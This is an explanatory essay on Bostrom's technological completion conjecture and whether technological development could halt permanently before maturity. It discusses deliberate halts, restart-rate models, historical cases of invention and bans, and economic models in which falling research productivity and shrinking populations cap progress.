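# Could Scientific and Technological Development Stop Before Technological Maturity?

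## What it would mean for development to cease

Technological development is the accumulation of practically useful knowledge over generations. Some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods, but humanity's total stock of this knowledge has grown over its history. Could it stop growing everywhere, permanently, while most of what technology could provide is still out of reach? This is a question in macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's very long-run future.

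In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He called this the technological completion conjecture. He also gave a weaker version, in which humanity will obtain most such capabilities in the long run if development continues on a broad front.

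### The terms of the conjecture

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to mean all the useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual for running meetings. Strictly speaking, the technology is the knowledge of how to build a tractor, not the tractor itself. On this definition, technological development would continue in a world that closed its laboratories but kept improving its farming methods, accounting and committees.

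A capability is something people are able to do, and several technologies may provide the same one. Bostrom defines neither "basic" nor "important", but the developments he discusses, such as control over the biochemistry of ageing and machines that surpass human intelligence, suggest the scale he has in mind. Because the claim concerns capabilities, it does not depend on any single invention. If funders neglect a line of research, Bostrom sees two ways in which the capability could still arrive. Researchers might reach it through some other technology, or better instruments and wider understanding might make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". In a footnote he compares research to pouring sand into a box of large but finite volume, which represents all the obtainable capabilities. The way one pours determines where the sand piles up first, but continued pouring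 eventually fills the box, assuming that sand can reach every part of it.

"Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anybody can build it now. People disagree about what that includes. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the problems of predicting long-term technological change, discusses sceptics who regard intelligence as inherently biological. If they are right, non-biological intelligence is not a possible technology, and its absence would not count against the conjecture. Bostrom recommends settling such disputes with what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physics to work out how systems that nobody can yet build would behave. He grants that the method will not always give a clear yes or no.

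Some sources state the idea more loosely. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends the claim to all technological capabilities "allowed by the laws of physics", dropping Bostrom's qualifiers "important" and "basic". A single trivial capability that nobody bothered to acquire would refute that version but not Bostrom's. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) starts by assuming that any technology physics does not prohibit will come about, "provided that sufficient resources are invested", whereas Bostrom requires only that development efforts continue. Takahashi's condition makes the claim safer but less informative, because if a technology failed to appear, one could always say that the resources were insufficient.

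Bostrom gives no threshold for the remaining phrase, "effectively cease". Because the condition refers to "efforts", a century of hard research without results does not count as ceasing. "Effectively" presumably means that development can cease even if a little research continues. A few people tinkering after the general enterprise has died would hardly count as continued development, though the same few people could matter a great deal if the enterprise were alive and had made their task easy. The stop also has to be permanent. If research breaks off for two centuries and then resumes, its results are only delayed, which is consistent with a claim about what humanity eventually obtains.

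### How humanity could fall short

Write E for the proposition that efforts do not effectively cease before the work is complete, and C for the proposition that humanity obtains all the important basic capabilities. The conjecture is then "if E, then C". When efforts do cease early, some capabilities stay unobtained, so C is false whenever E is. The probability of falling short therefore splits into two parts:

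P(not C) = P(not E) + P(E) × P(not C, given E)

Someone who fully accepts the conjecture sets the last factor to zero, so the chance of falling short equals the chance that efforts cease. Bostrom points out that one can accept the conjecture and deny its antecedent. He also insists that the conjecture is not a tautology, and describes two ways research could continue indefinitely while C still turned out false.

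One possible obstacle is sheer difficulty. A technology might be consistent with physics yet remain out of reach "even after an indefinitely prolonged development effort". Bostrom thinks this would require a problem that can't be broken into feasible steps, because a series of feasible steps, however long and hard, only takes time. An example would be an enormously complex, error-intolerant system that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts.

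The other possibility is that a capability is within reach but nobody ever develops it, although other research continues. A permanent ban on a single technology is an example. If every state outlawed some line of research and nobody ever broke the law, but physics, medicine and engineering otherwise flourished for ten thousand years, development would not have ceased and E would be true. If the ban also kept humanity from an important basic capability, C would be false and the ban would be a counterexample to the conjecture. Even many such bans would amount to an end of development only if together they covered nearly everything.

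Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) offers a possible real case. He finds it plausible that opponents stopped certain nuclear technologies with large commercial potential, even without a direct legislative ban, by making development so costly that in practice nobody pursued it. Engineers therefore explored much less of the field than they might have. But Nielsen writes "stopped (or considerably delayed)", and a delay of fifty years does not refute a claim about the long run. Also, if the abandoned reactors would have supplied cheap and plentiful electricity, and some other source eventually supplies it instead, humanity has lost a technology but no basic capability. To refute the conjecture, a ban must permanently block every route to the capability.

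However, Bostrom's argument about neglected research applies less strongly to banned research. Somebody will do neglected research on a whim once it becomes easy enough. But people who enforce a ban have a reason to watch for such work, and general progress may also improve their monitoring tools.

### Maturity and stagnation

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) calls the end point of development "technological maturity" and defines it as the attainment of capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run emulations of whole brains on extremely powerful computers. It would count as mature even if it did none of this, provided it "could easily and quickly develop and deploy" such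 technologies if it decided to.

A society that has renounced one technology for good, but could produce it within a year of changing its mind, may therefore count as mature, even though its ban is an exception to the completion conjecture on a strict reading of "obtained". The words "close to" in the definition of maturity leave room for a few missing capabilities in any case. So humanity could reach maturity even if the conjecture is false.

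How to interpret a slowdown depends on where the feasible maximum lies. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), which looks for a mundane explanation of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, raises the possibility that technological change is already becoming more modest. Its evidence includes flattening growth in the "Top 500" list of supercomputers. It also suggests that identifying dark matter, unlike understanding electromagnetism or thermodynamics, would lead to no obvious new technology. If the maximum were that low, a civilisation that levelled off slightly above the present would have reached maturity and would miss out on little. Bostrom puts the maximum far higher, because he finds nothing in known physics that rules out a radical transformation of the human condition. Flattening growth in one class of machine is weak evidence against him, since it would look much the same whether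 the machines were near a physical limit or their builders were short of money and good designs.

Never reaching maturity is one of the outcomes that Bostrom classes as existential catastrophes. An existential risk, as he defines it, threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of developing in desirable ways. He distinguishes four classes:

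- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later developments permanently ruin them

Permanent stagnation has three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. On a plateau, progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers over and over.

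Extinction would also end research, but under stagnation somebody remains who could in principle start again, so anyone who claims that stagnation would be permanent has to explain why nobody does. The survivors need not be biologically human. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so development would continue if a successor species carried on the work. The recurrent pattern also overlaps with extinction, because Bostrom concedes in a note that the cycles are not literally never-ending. They go on for a very long time and end in extinction, without ever reaching maturity. Whether stagnation is as bad as extinction is a separate and partly ethical question.

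### Halted effort, failed effort and the kinds of halt

Technology can stagnate permanently even if research continues. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) lists possible causes of a "crunch", the forerunner of the "permanent stagnation" class in Bostrom's later four-class scheme. One is a world government or other static social order that stops technological progress. Another is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a radically more advanced condition proves so difficult that humanity never manages it. Either could stop technological capability from rising, but only the static order is a case of development ceasing, because hardly anyone is still trying to advance technology. Under technological arrest, many researchers may still be at work. If they keep trying forever and never reach capabilities that physics permits, the conjecture is false.

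Repeated failure can eventually lead people to stop trying. If a field goes long enough without results, funders may withdraw and students may choose other careers, until nobody is left working in it.

Recurrent collapse is harder to classify because Bostrom's definition does not settle whether it counts as effective cessation or as another exception to the conjecture. Research resumes after each collapse, so efforts do not cease over the long run. But each collapse destroys much of what they achieved, and one could call this effective cessation because nothing accumulates past a certain point.

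Stops in development effort can differ in breadth and intended length. A general halt ends all development efforts worldwide. A selective ban prohibits only one technology or line of research. A pause, whether in one field or all of them, is a halt intended to end on some date or once some condition holds. Bans and pauses are deliberate by definition. A deliberate general halt is usually called relinquishment, but a general halt could also happen without anyone intending it. Bostrom allows for institutions and attitudes that block further development as a side effect of something else.

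One kind of stop can also become another. A pause becomes permanent if nobody ever meets the condition for lifting it. A selective ban can affect much more than its target, because technologies depend on one another. Takahashi notes, for example, that there would have been no telephone without the microphone. Prohibiting a widely used component or instrument could therefore prevent a good deal of research that the ban was never meant to restrict. Delay alone matters comparatively little on the timescales of this literature. Bostrom calls even several million years "brief" compared with the time available for using the resources of the cosmos.

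Whether a dangerous technology can be avoided permanently or only delayed matters considerably for policy. If efforts never cease and the conjecture is true, a government that refuses to develop such a technology can influence when it arrives and what defences exist by then, but cannot prevent it from ever arriving. Policy can then reasonably focus on the order in which technologies arrive, which is the idea behind differential technological development. If efforts can cease, some dangerous technologies might never arrive, but measures that slow research in general also risk slowing it permanently. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than a sudden extinction disaster. He added that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to look at such scenarios more closely.

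## Why a halt must be worldwide and lasting

An explanation of a permanent general halt must cover both what stops research and what keeps it stopped, which may have different causes. A war could destroy most of the world's laboratories in a week, but research would start again unless the war also left the survivors unable or unwilling to rebuild. It is usually harder to explain why research would stay stopped, since people anywhere could restart it in any later century.

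Bostrom asks how enough people would become unwilling to continue research and innovation, which at present look unstoppable. He also asks how a decision to stop would take effect in every country and against every underground movement, and how the policy would survive for tens of thousands of years or longer. He adds that the means of enforcement might themselves transform the human condition.

A halt that nobody chose doesn't require people to be unwilling to do research, since it could happen because too few people remain to do it. But any halt, chosen or not, would have to be worldwide and lasting. Bostrom notes that every societal collapse in history has been local, which leaves other advanced societies free to continue where the failed one left off. Other societies could also continue if only some refused to do research.

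Indifference to progress probably wouldn't halt development either. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who held that throughout prehistory and most of recorded history people expected no change in their material conditions. They accumulated technology anyway, though too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. A world that lost its faith in progress might return to that pace, but development would stop completely only if something also deterred people from making small improvements as they worked.

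### The restart rate

Let r be the restart rate, the probability per year that halted research resumes somewhere and nobody stops it again. If r is constant, the probability that a halt lasts T years is exp(−rT).

| Restart rate per year | Still halted after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
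| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a halt to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the annual chance of a restart, r, has to be about 0.007%, or one restart per 14,400 years on average. A rate of 1% would look like a great success to the people enforcing the halt, most of whom would never see it fail, but the halt would almost certainly end within 10,000 years.

The worldwide restart rate rises with the number of groups able to restart. If 50 independent groups each have a 1% chance of restarting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For the halt to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, each group would have to restart only about once in 720,000 years on average. Even if 49 of the groups never restarted, a 1% annual chance from the last one would be too high for the halt to last that long.

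Real groups are not independent, however. One government might supervise them all, or they might share a religion that forbids research, and then they would tend to keep or abandon the halt together. If all 50 always acted together, the yearly chance of the halt ending would be 1% instead of 39%. A halt is therefore more likely to last if a common cause restrains everyone than if it depends on many separate decisions.

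A suppressed attempt to resume research also doesn't count as a restart. The restart rate is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by the fraction that survive. With one attempt a year, the enforcers can miss only about one in 14,400 if the halt is to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years. They could improve those odds by catching more attempts or by making people less inclined to try.

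Uncertainty about r, the chance per year that a halt ends, makes a lasting halt more likely than the average value of r suggests. Suppose someone thinks r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.0001%. The average is about 0.5%, and at a constant 0.5% a halt would have practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if r is actually 0.0001%, the halt will almost certainly last that long, so the overall chance is about 50%. Someone can therefore expect most halts to fail quickly and still take a permanent one seriously, but they need a believable mechanism that could make r extremely small.

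### Falling rates and extinction

The restart rate might also fall over time, as the people who remember how to do research die, institutions adapt to doing without it, and enforcers learn from the attempts they catch. A falling rate allows a permanent halt only if it falls fast enough.

Suppose the annual rate of restarting development is r(t) = 0.01/(1 + t/100)², where t is the number of years since the halt began. The rate starts at 1% a year and falls to 0.25% after a century. The chance that nobody ever restarts development is then 37%. Most of the risk comes early, so a halt that has already lasted 1,000 years has a 91% chance of lasting forever.

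Now suppose r(t) = 0.01/(1 + t/100). The rate again starts at 1%, but falls only to 0.5% after a century. The chance that the halt survives is 50% after 100 years and 1% after 10,000. A restart eventually happens with probability one, because the yearly rates add up to a total that grows without limit, whereas with the faster fall they total 1 over the whole future, which gives a survival chance of exp(−1).

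Bostrom makes the same point about recurrent collapse. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough to a much more advanced condition, the pattern is certain to end eventually unless that chance approaches zero quickly enough. He thinks a plateau might last longer than recurrent collapse because a plateau, unlike repeated collapse and rebuilding, is compatible with complete stasis. A very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance and population control could in principle keep lowering the chance of change.

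It is easier to imagine the yearly chance of a restart falling for a few centuries than falling towards zero forever. Enforcers get careless, rulers quarrel over the succession, and each generation has to accept the prohibition anew. If such things keep that chance above some fixed minimum, the halt must eventually end. With a minimum of one in a million per year, the median wait would be about 690,000 years, which is still only a delay on the timescale of Bostrom's argument.

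A halt is permanent for humanity if it lasts until humanity dies out. If restart and extinction have constant yearly rates r and x, the probability that extinction comes first is x/(r + x). With r at 0.1% and x at 0.01%, that probability is about 9%. If r falls to 0.001% and x stays the same, it rises to about 91%. So permanent stagnation can be the likely outcome even if the restart rate never reaches zero, provided that the extinction rate is higher.

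### What would make people start again

Competition is one source of pressure to adopt new technology. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Historians of technology sometimes say that technology only opens a door and people can choose whether to walk through, but Dafoe said "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

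Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, makes a related argument within the Marxist theory of history. He holds that a state or culture with more advanced technology is more likely to survive economic and military conflict. If so, technology can spread even when few societies care about progress, because those that fall behind are more likely to disappear.

Farming may be an example of a technology that spread without making most people's lives better. Dafoe cites evidence that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined for a long time after the agricultural revolution. The case is weaker evidence about whether a deliberate refusal could hold, since no worldwide authority was trying to keep farming out.

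Japan's rulers had authority only within their own borders. They had tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation the country was importing Western industry and weapons. The parallel is loose because Japan had not halted all technical development, but a country that did would face the same military pressure from any country that kept developing.

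If everyone has stopped, no rival is ahead and nobody has to catch up. Each state may still be tempted to get ahead, so each has a motive to watch its neighbours and punish cheating. Competition threatens the halt much more once someone has resumed research and gained an advantage from it, because the others then have reason to follow, and suppressing the restart means confronting a stronger opponent. In the model, competition may therefore do more to help an attempt to restart research survive than to cause one.

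A halt that any one group can break could also end through an honest mistake. Suppose that resuming research would be a bad idea, and that 50 groups judge the matter independently, each with a 95% chance of getting it right. The chance that all 50 get it right is only about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one group restarts research in the mistaken belief that it is doing good. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic of them. If resuming would be a good idea, at least one group would almost certainly recognize this and restart, so the halt would be fragile in that case too.

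The unilateralist's curse applies only when a group can act alone. A philosopher can work alone with a notebook, but a researcher who needs advanced microscopes, purified chemicals and trained technicians may depend on suppliers in many countries, and any of those suppliers could refuse to help.

How many groups can act alone depends partly on cost. If the price of a $10 billion project halved every five years, it would fall to about $10 million after 50 years, and far more organisations could pay for it. Economic growth has a similar effect even if the price stays the same. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the past half century, the world would be almost 50 times richer in 2100 than when he wrote, and one modest-sized country might have as much wealth as the whole world had at the time of his writing.

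These trends threaten a selective ban much more than a general halt. Costs usually fall because people somewhere are improving tools and methods, and Bostrom regards technological innovation as the main driver of long-run growth, so a general halt would prevent most of the growth and most of the fall in costs. His argument that general progress eventually makes a neglected technology easy to develop also applies mainly to a selective ban, because it assumes that research continues elsewhere. Under a general halt, the main risk would come from existing knowledge and equipment.

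### Is the path of technology already fixed?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go well beyond Bostrom's completion conjecture, which leaves the order of development open and applies only if development efforts continue. They claim that the choices people make now will have little effect on which technologies humanity develops, in what order or by what route, and that bans can only delay the outcome. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and it closes with a recruitment notice. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but they also offer historical evidence.

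Much of the evidence concerns simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who considered independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed special explanation.

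These cases are good evidence that research seldom depends on a particular person. If Hall had taken up another career, Héroult would still have found the process that year, so stopping individual inventors achieves little while others in their field carry on. But each pair worked in a period of active research and drew on much the same published knowledge. That they made their discoveries at nearly the same time is therefore poor evidence about how soon anyone would resume research in a world where it had stopped.

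Isolated civilisations are a better test because they didn't draw on the same knowledge. Barnett and colleagues point out that when the Spaniards arrived in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both they and the Aztecs had irrigated farming, a concept of zero, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. This supports the idea that people facing similar problems tend to find similar solutions, but not that they find them at similar times, since only the Spaniards had ocean-going ships and firearms.

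Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations developed independently, but it is an awkward example. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines well over a thousand years ago, but apparently did not use them for serious transport until much later. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. That explains why they had no heavy carts, but a wheelbarrow would still have been useful on a building site.

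Other inventions also seem to have appeared long after they became feasible. Manufacturers introduced wheeled luggage only in the 1970s, although people had long had both wheels and luggage. Flying paper lanterns, which rise on hot air, reportedly existed before AD 200, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. Perhaps a balloon large enough to carry a person needed better fabric than earlier societies could afford, in which case the real delay was shorter. Even so, these examples count against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible.

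They also appeal to the "tech tree", the chain of dependencies in which lens grinding has to come before the telescope. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes an attempt to place all major inventions on a timeline and show the connections between them. It traces revolvers to the 1500s and connects them with movie cameras. Such dependencies constrain the order of inventions, but they don't limit how long people may take to make the next one.

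Under the restart model, even a halt as slow to end as the wait for the balloon would be unlikely to last indefinitely. If the balloon really was feasible by AD 200, the wait of roughly 1,600 years corresponds to a restart rate of about 0.06% a year. At that rate, a halt would have only a 0.2% chance of lasting 10,000 years. This estimate rests on a single case, and the rate for a halt to research could be lower or higher. It could be lower if the halt were enforced, since nobody was trying to prevent the balloon's invention. It could be higher because research in general could resume with any of thousands of inventions.

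Barnett and colleagues argue more narrowly that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Late inventions such as wheeled luggage are not evidence against this claim, because they offer no such advantage. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning appears to be a counterexample to the idea that people cannot forgo a technology, but they discount it because cloning would take decades or centuries to confer any advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. As examples of failed controls, they cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

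In both failures, a single state was trying to contain something that people elsewhere wanted and could use. These cases illustrate Bostrom's question about reach very well, but they are little help in judging a prohibition that every government enforced. The historical record is also lopsided in favour of Barnett and colleagues, because failures are final and any ban still in force could yet fail. No ban could yet have lasted long enough to satisfy someone who doubts that a halt can last 10,000 years.

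*Making AI Inevitable*, which appeared as a preprint nine months before the Mechanize essay, treats such confidence as a philosophy of history more than a technical finding. It distinguishes "strong" transformationalists, who think AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who think this likely. Bostrom belongs to the weak group because he expects this outcome only if technological development continues and superintelligence is feasible. Barnett and colleagues would belong to the strong group. They assume that development will continue, which anyone who expects a halt denies.

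The paper also recounts earlier attempts to find a law of progress. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that the pace of technological change would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later proposed a more careful law, in which each technology levels off but a succession of new ones keeps overall progress exponential. This answers the objection that a particular technology, such as the microchip, will reach its limits, but it does not address a general halt, which would end the succession.

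None of this makes a lasting halt likely. If showing that technology will transform the world takes a lot of argument, showing that every society will refrain from research for 10,000 years takes at least as much. However, *Making AI Inevitable* points out that belief in inevitability can help make itself true, because people who are convinced that a powerful technology is coming anyway have a reason to compete to get it first. Luke Drago, a technology entrepreneur, rejects total technological determinism in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first.

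The restart rate would also depend on such beliefs. If every government expected another to resume research within ten years, each would have a strong reason to resume first. If they all expected the halt to hold, they would lose little by waiting, and the same governments could leave the same laboratories idle for much longer.

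## Running out of researchers or of ideas within reach

Technological progress could also fade without anyone forbidding it or deciding to stop. In many economic models of growth, the pace of progress is the number of researchers multiplied by how much progress each makes. If each researcher achieves less as the easier ideas run out, progress can continue at the same pace only while the number of researchers keeps rising. That becomes difficult once the world's population starts to shrink.

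### How much harder ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working to improve it. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, or grew roughly 35% a year. Sustaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by a factor of about 18.

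"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. This partly adjusts for talent, because if laboratories hire weaker researchers as they expand and pay them less, measured research effort rises by less than the headcount.

An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives these results:

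| Field and period | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Growth of total factor productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth of transistor density | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Growth of yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | Growth of yield per acre | 6-fold | 12-fold |
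| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved each year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, its growth in the United States slowed by somewhat less than half, while research effort rose 23-fold. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell 41-fold, mostly because effort rose.

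The size of the change depends on what one counts. For chips, the fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how one divides up the spending of companies that also make other things. For cotton, research productivity rose slightly if one includes research on pest and weed control. But it fell nearly everywhere else, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews complementary evidence of a decline.

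Critics object to this measure of research productivity, and the OECD considers the choice of measure central to the dispute over the findings. If a team of plant breeders of constant size adds two bushels per acre every year, its productivity falls by this measure, because two bushels are a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

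The medical results partly address the objection, because they measure progress in drugs approved and years of life saved, not in percentages. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because 1985 was close to the peak of productivity in cancer research, which had been rising until the mid-1980s. Published trials are also a rough measure of effort. But the number of new drugs per unit of research fell too, and neither problem affects that result.

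Growth in the US economy as a whole, including new industries such as electronics and biotechnology, has held roughly steady only because research effort rose so much. This counts against the idea, found in Ray Kurzweil's law of progress, that new industries can sustain progress as each older one runs out of improvements.

### What a shrinking population would do

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, combines these findings with falling birth rates. His model has one central equation:

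(dA/dt)/A = α N^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If λ is less than one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Jones assumes that everyone can have ideas while working, so N is the whole population. The results would be the same if researchers were a fixed share of the population.

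Suppose first that the population grows at rate n. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if N^λ and A^β grow equally fast, because otherwise the right-hand side would change. N^λ grows at λn, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology, so technology must grow at λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1% a year, technology improves by a third of a percent a year in the long run.

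If the population is constant, technology keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly, and its growth rate approaches zero. Its level after t years is A0(1 + βgt)^(1/β), where A0 is its present level and g its present growth rate. With g at 1% and β at 3, technology reaches ten times today's level after about 33,000 years and a hundred times after 33 million. A thousandfold improvement would take 33 billion years, much longer than the Earth will remain habitable. So even a stable population that never stopped doing research could fail to reach technological maturity, if maturity requires an improvement that large.

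If the population shrinks at a rate η, technology approaches a ceiling:

A0(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

With g = 1%, β = 3, λ = 1 and η = 1%, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's level. A population shrinking by 1% a year will do as much work in total, over all future years, as today's population would do in 100 years if its size stayed constant. Progress therefore stops at the level a constant population would reach after a century.

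The ceiling depends a good deal on the parameters. Jones also uses λ = 3/4 with β = 2, which fits the evidence about as well and gives a ceiling of 1.9. An older family of growth models, in which ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), gives a ceiling of 2.7. So a shrinking population is enough to stop progress even if ideas are not getting harder to find.

Fields also differ widely in β, so running out of researchers might limit farming far more than computing. In their online appendix (2019), Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for chips and 6 for corn seed. The figure for chips is low despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity because chips improved so much in that time that the difficulty rose only slightly with each doubling. If β stayed at 0.2 and physics allowed it, a community of chip researchers shrinking by 1% a year could still improve density about 33,000-fold.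 Corn breeders whose numbers shrank at the same rate would stop well short of doubling their yields.

### How likely is such a decline, and would it last?

Jones used United Nations figures from 2019 that put fertility at 1.7 children per woman both in China and, on average, in high-income countries. By 2024 the UN's estimate for China was about 1.0. Its central projection that year was that world fertility would fall from about 2.25 to 2.1, roughly the replacement level, in the late 2040s and to about 1.8 by 2100. World population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and be shrinking by only around 0.1% a year at the end of the century.

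The decline would speed up later if fertility stayed below replacement. The table assumes 30 years per generation and uses Jones's formula with β = 3, λ = 1 and g = 1%.

| Children per woman | Yearly decline | Years until the population falls by 90% | Ceiling on technology (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.16% | 1,400 | 2.7 |
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 450 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 200 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 120 | 1.4 |

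Jones's worked case of a 1% decline therefore corresponds to a world with roughly 1.55 children per woman, which is well below the UN's central projection for 2100 but above the present rate in many rich countries. Technology would cover half the remaining distance to its ceiling in about 50 years. (Jones reports 85 to 133 years, which his formula yields for a decline of 0.5%.)

More people could become researchers, which would make up for the falling population for a time. Only about one person in a thousand does research for a living today. But even if that share rose tenfold at once and stayed there, the ceiling in the 1% case would rise only from 1.6 to 3.1, because the additional researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner and the population would keep shrinking.

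Knowledge might also be lost. Jones assumes that people can store what they know forever, and says that if knowledge instead decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall. In Tasmania, the stock of technology did decline over thousands of years. But the Tasmanians had no writing, so their case is better evidence about small isolated groups than about a literate world with digital archives and a billion people.

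The model's population eventually vanishes, so it doesn't strictly describe permanent stagnation. A population of eight billion that shrinks by 1% a year would fall to one person in about 2,300 years. Humanity survives only if the decline ends. If the population then holds steady, slow progress resumes, unless too few people remain to keep up research.

Fertility also seems unlikely to stay low in every group for that long. Jones notes that evolution might favour groups with many children and mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman. If a group of one million people grew by 2% a year while the other eight billion people shrank in number by 1% a year, the group would outnumber everyone else in about 300 years. However, the group would have to keep its children from adopting their neighbours' habits, and its members would have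 to take up research. Today, the ways of life that lead to very large families often leave little room for scientific work.

Jones finds that governments could wait too long to try to raise birth rates. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, parents have too few because they ignore the benefit that their children's ideas bring to everyone else. A government that corrected for this early enough would return the world to a growing population and rising living standards. If it waited too long, the population would have shrunk and new ideas would have become so rare that an extra child would add almost nothing to knowledge. Even the best policy would then let the population keep declining. With the values Jones chose, it is too late once productivity growth drops below 0.1% a year.

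This trap depends on what people want from policy. Jones's planner weighs consumption against the number of people and does not count the end of humanity as a separate loss. Real governments might support larger families to avoid disappearing, regardless of how much an extra child would contribute to research. Generous payments to parents have usually raised fertility only a little, but no government has yet faced a 90% fall in population.

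The philosopher William MacAskill, who devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation, puts the chance that the world enters a long stagnation this century at roughly one in three. He thinks it would more likely last for centuries than for millennia, partly because it would end if just one of many societies started growing again. But he points out that its expected length can still be long. With a 90% chance of lasting two centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, the expected length is almost 1,200 years. The one-in-three figure is his personal judgement of the chance of entering stagnation, and the chance that stagnation never ends must be much smaller.

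### Arguments that science itself will end

People worried about the end of discovery long before economists measured research productivity. In *The Idea of Progress* (1920), the historian J. B. Bury observed that scientists had made progress for three or four hundred years and asked how anyone could be sure they would not one day meet an impassable barrier.

Later writers suggested what the barrier might be. Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist, argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that a science with a limited subject ends when it succeeds. Geographers ran out of continents, and he expected geneticists to run out of fundamental questions about heredity. He added that prosperity would weaken the ambition that drives people to do research. The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, such as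 evolution and quantum mechanics, and would mostly fill in details from then on.

Even if Horgan is right about fundamental theory, technology could keep advancing for a very long time. Engineers have known the laws that govern ordinary matter for about a century and are still finding new uses for them. The loss of ambition that Stent predicted would threaten development more directly, but it would have to affect every society for as long as the halt lasted.

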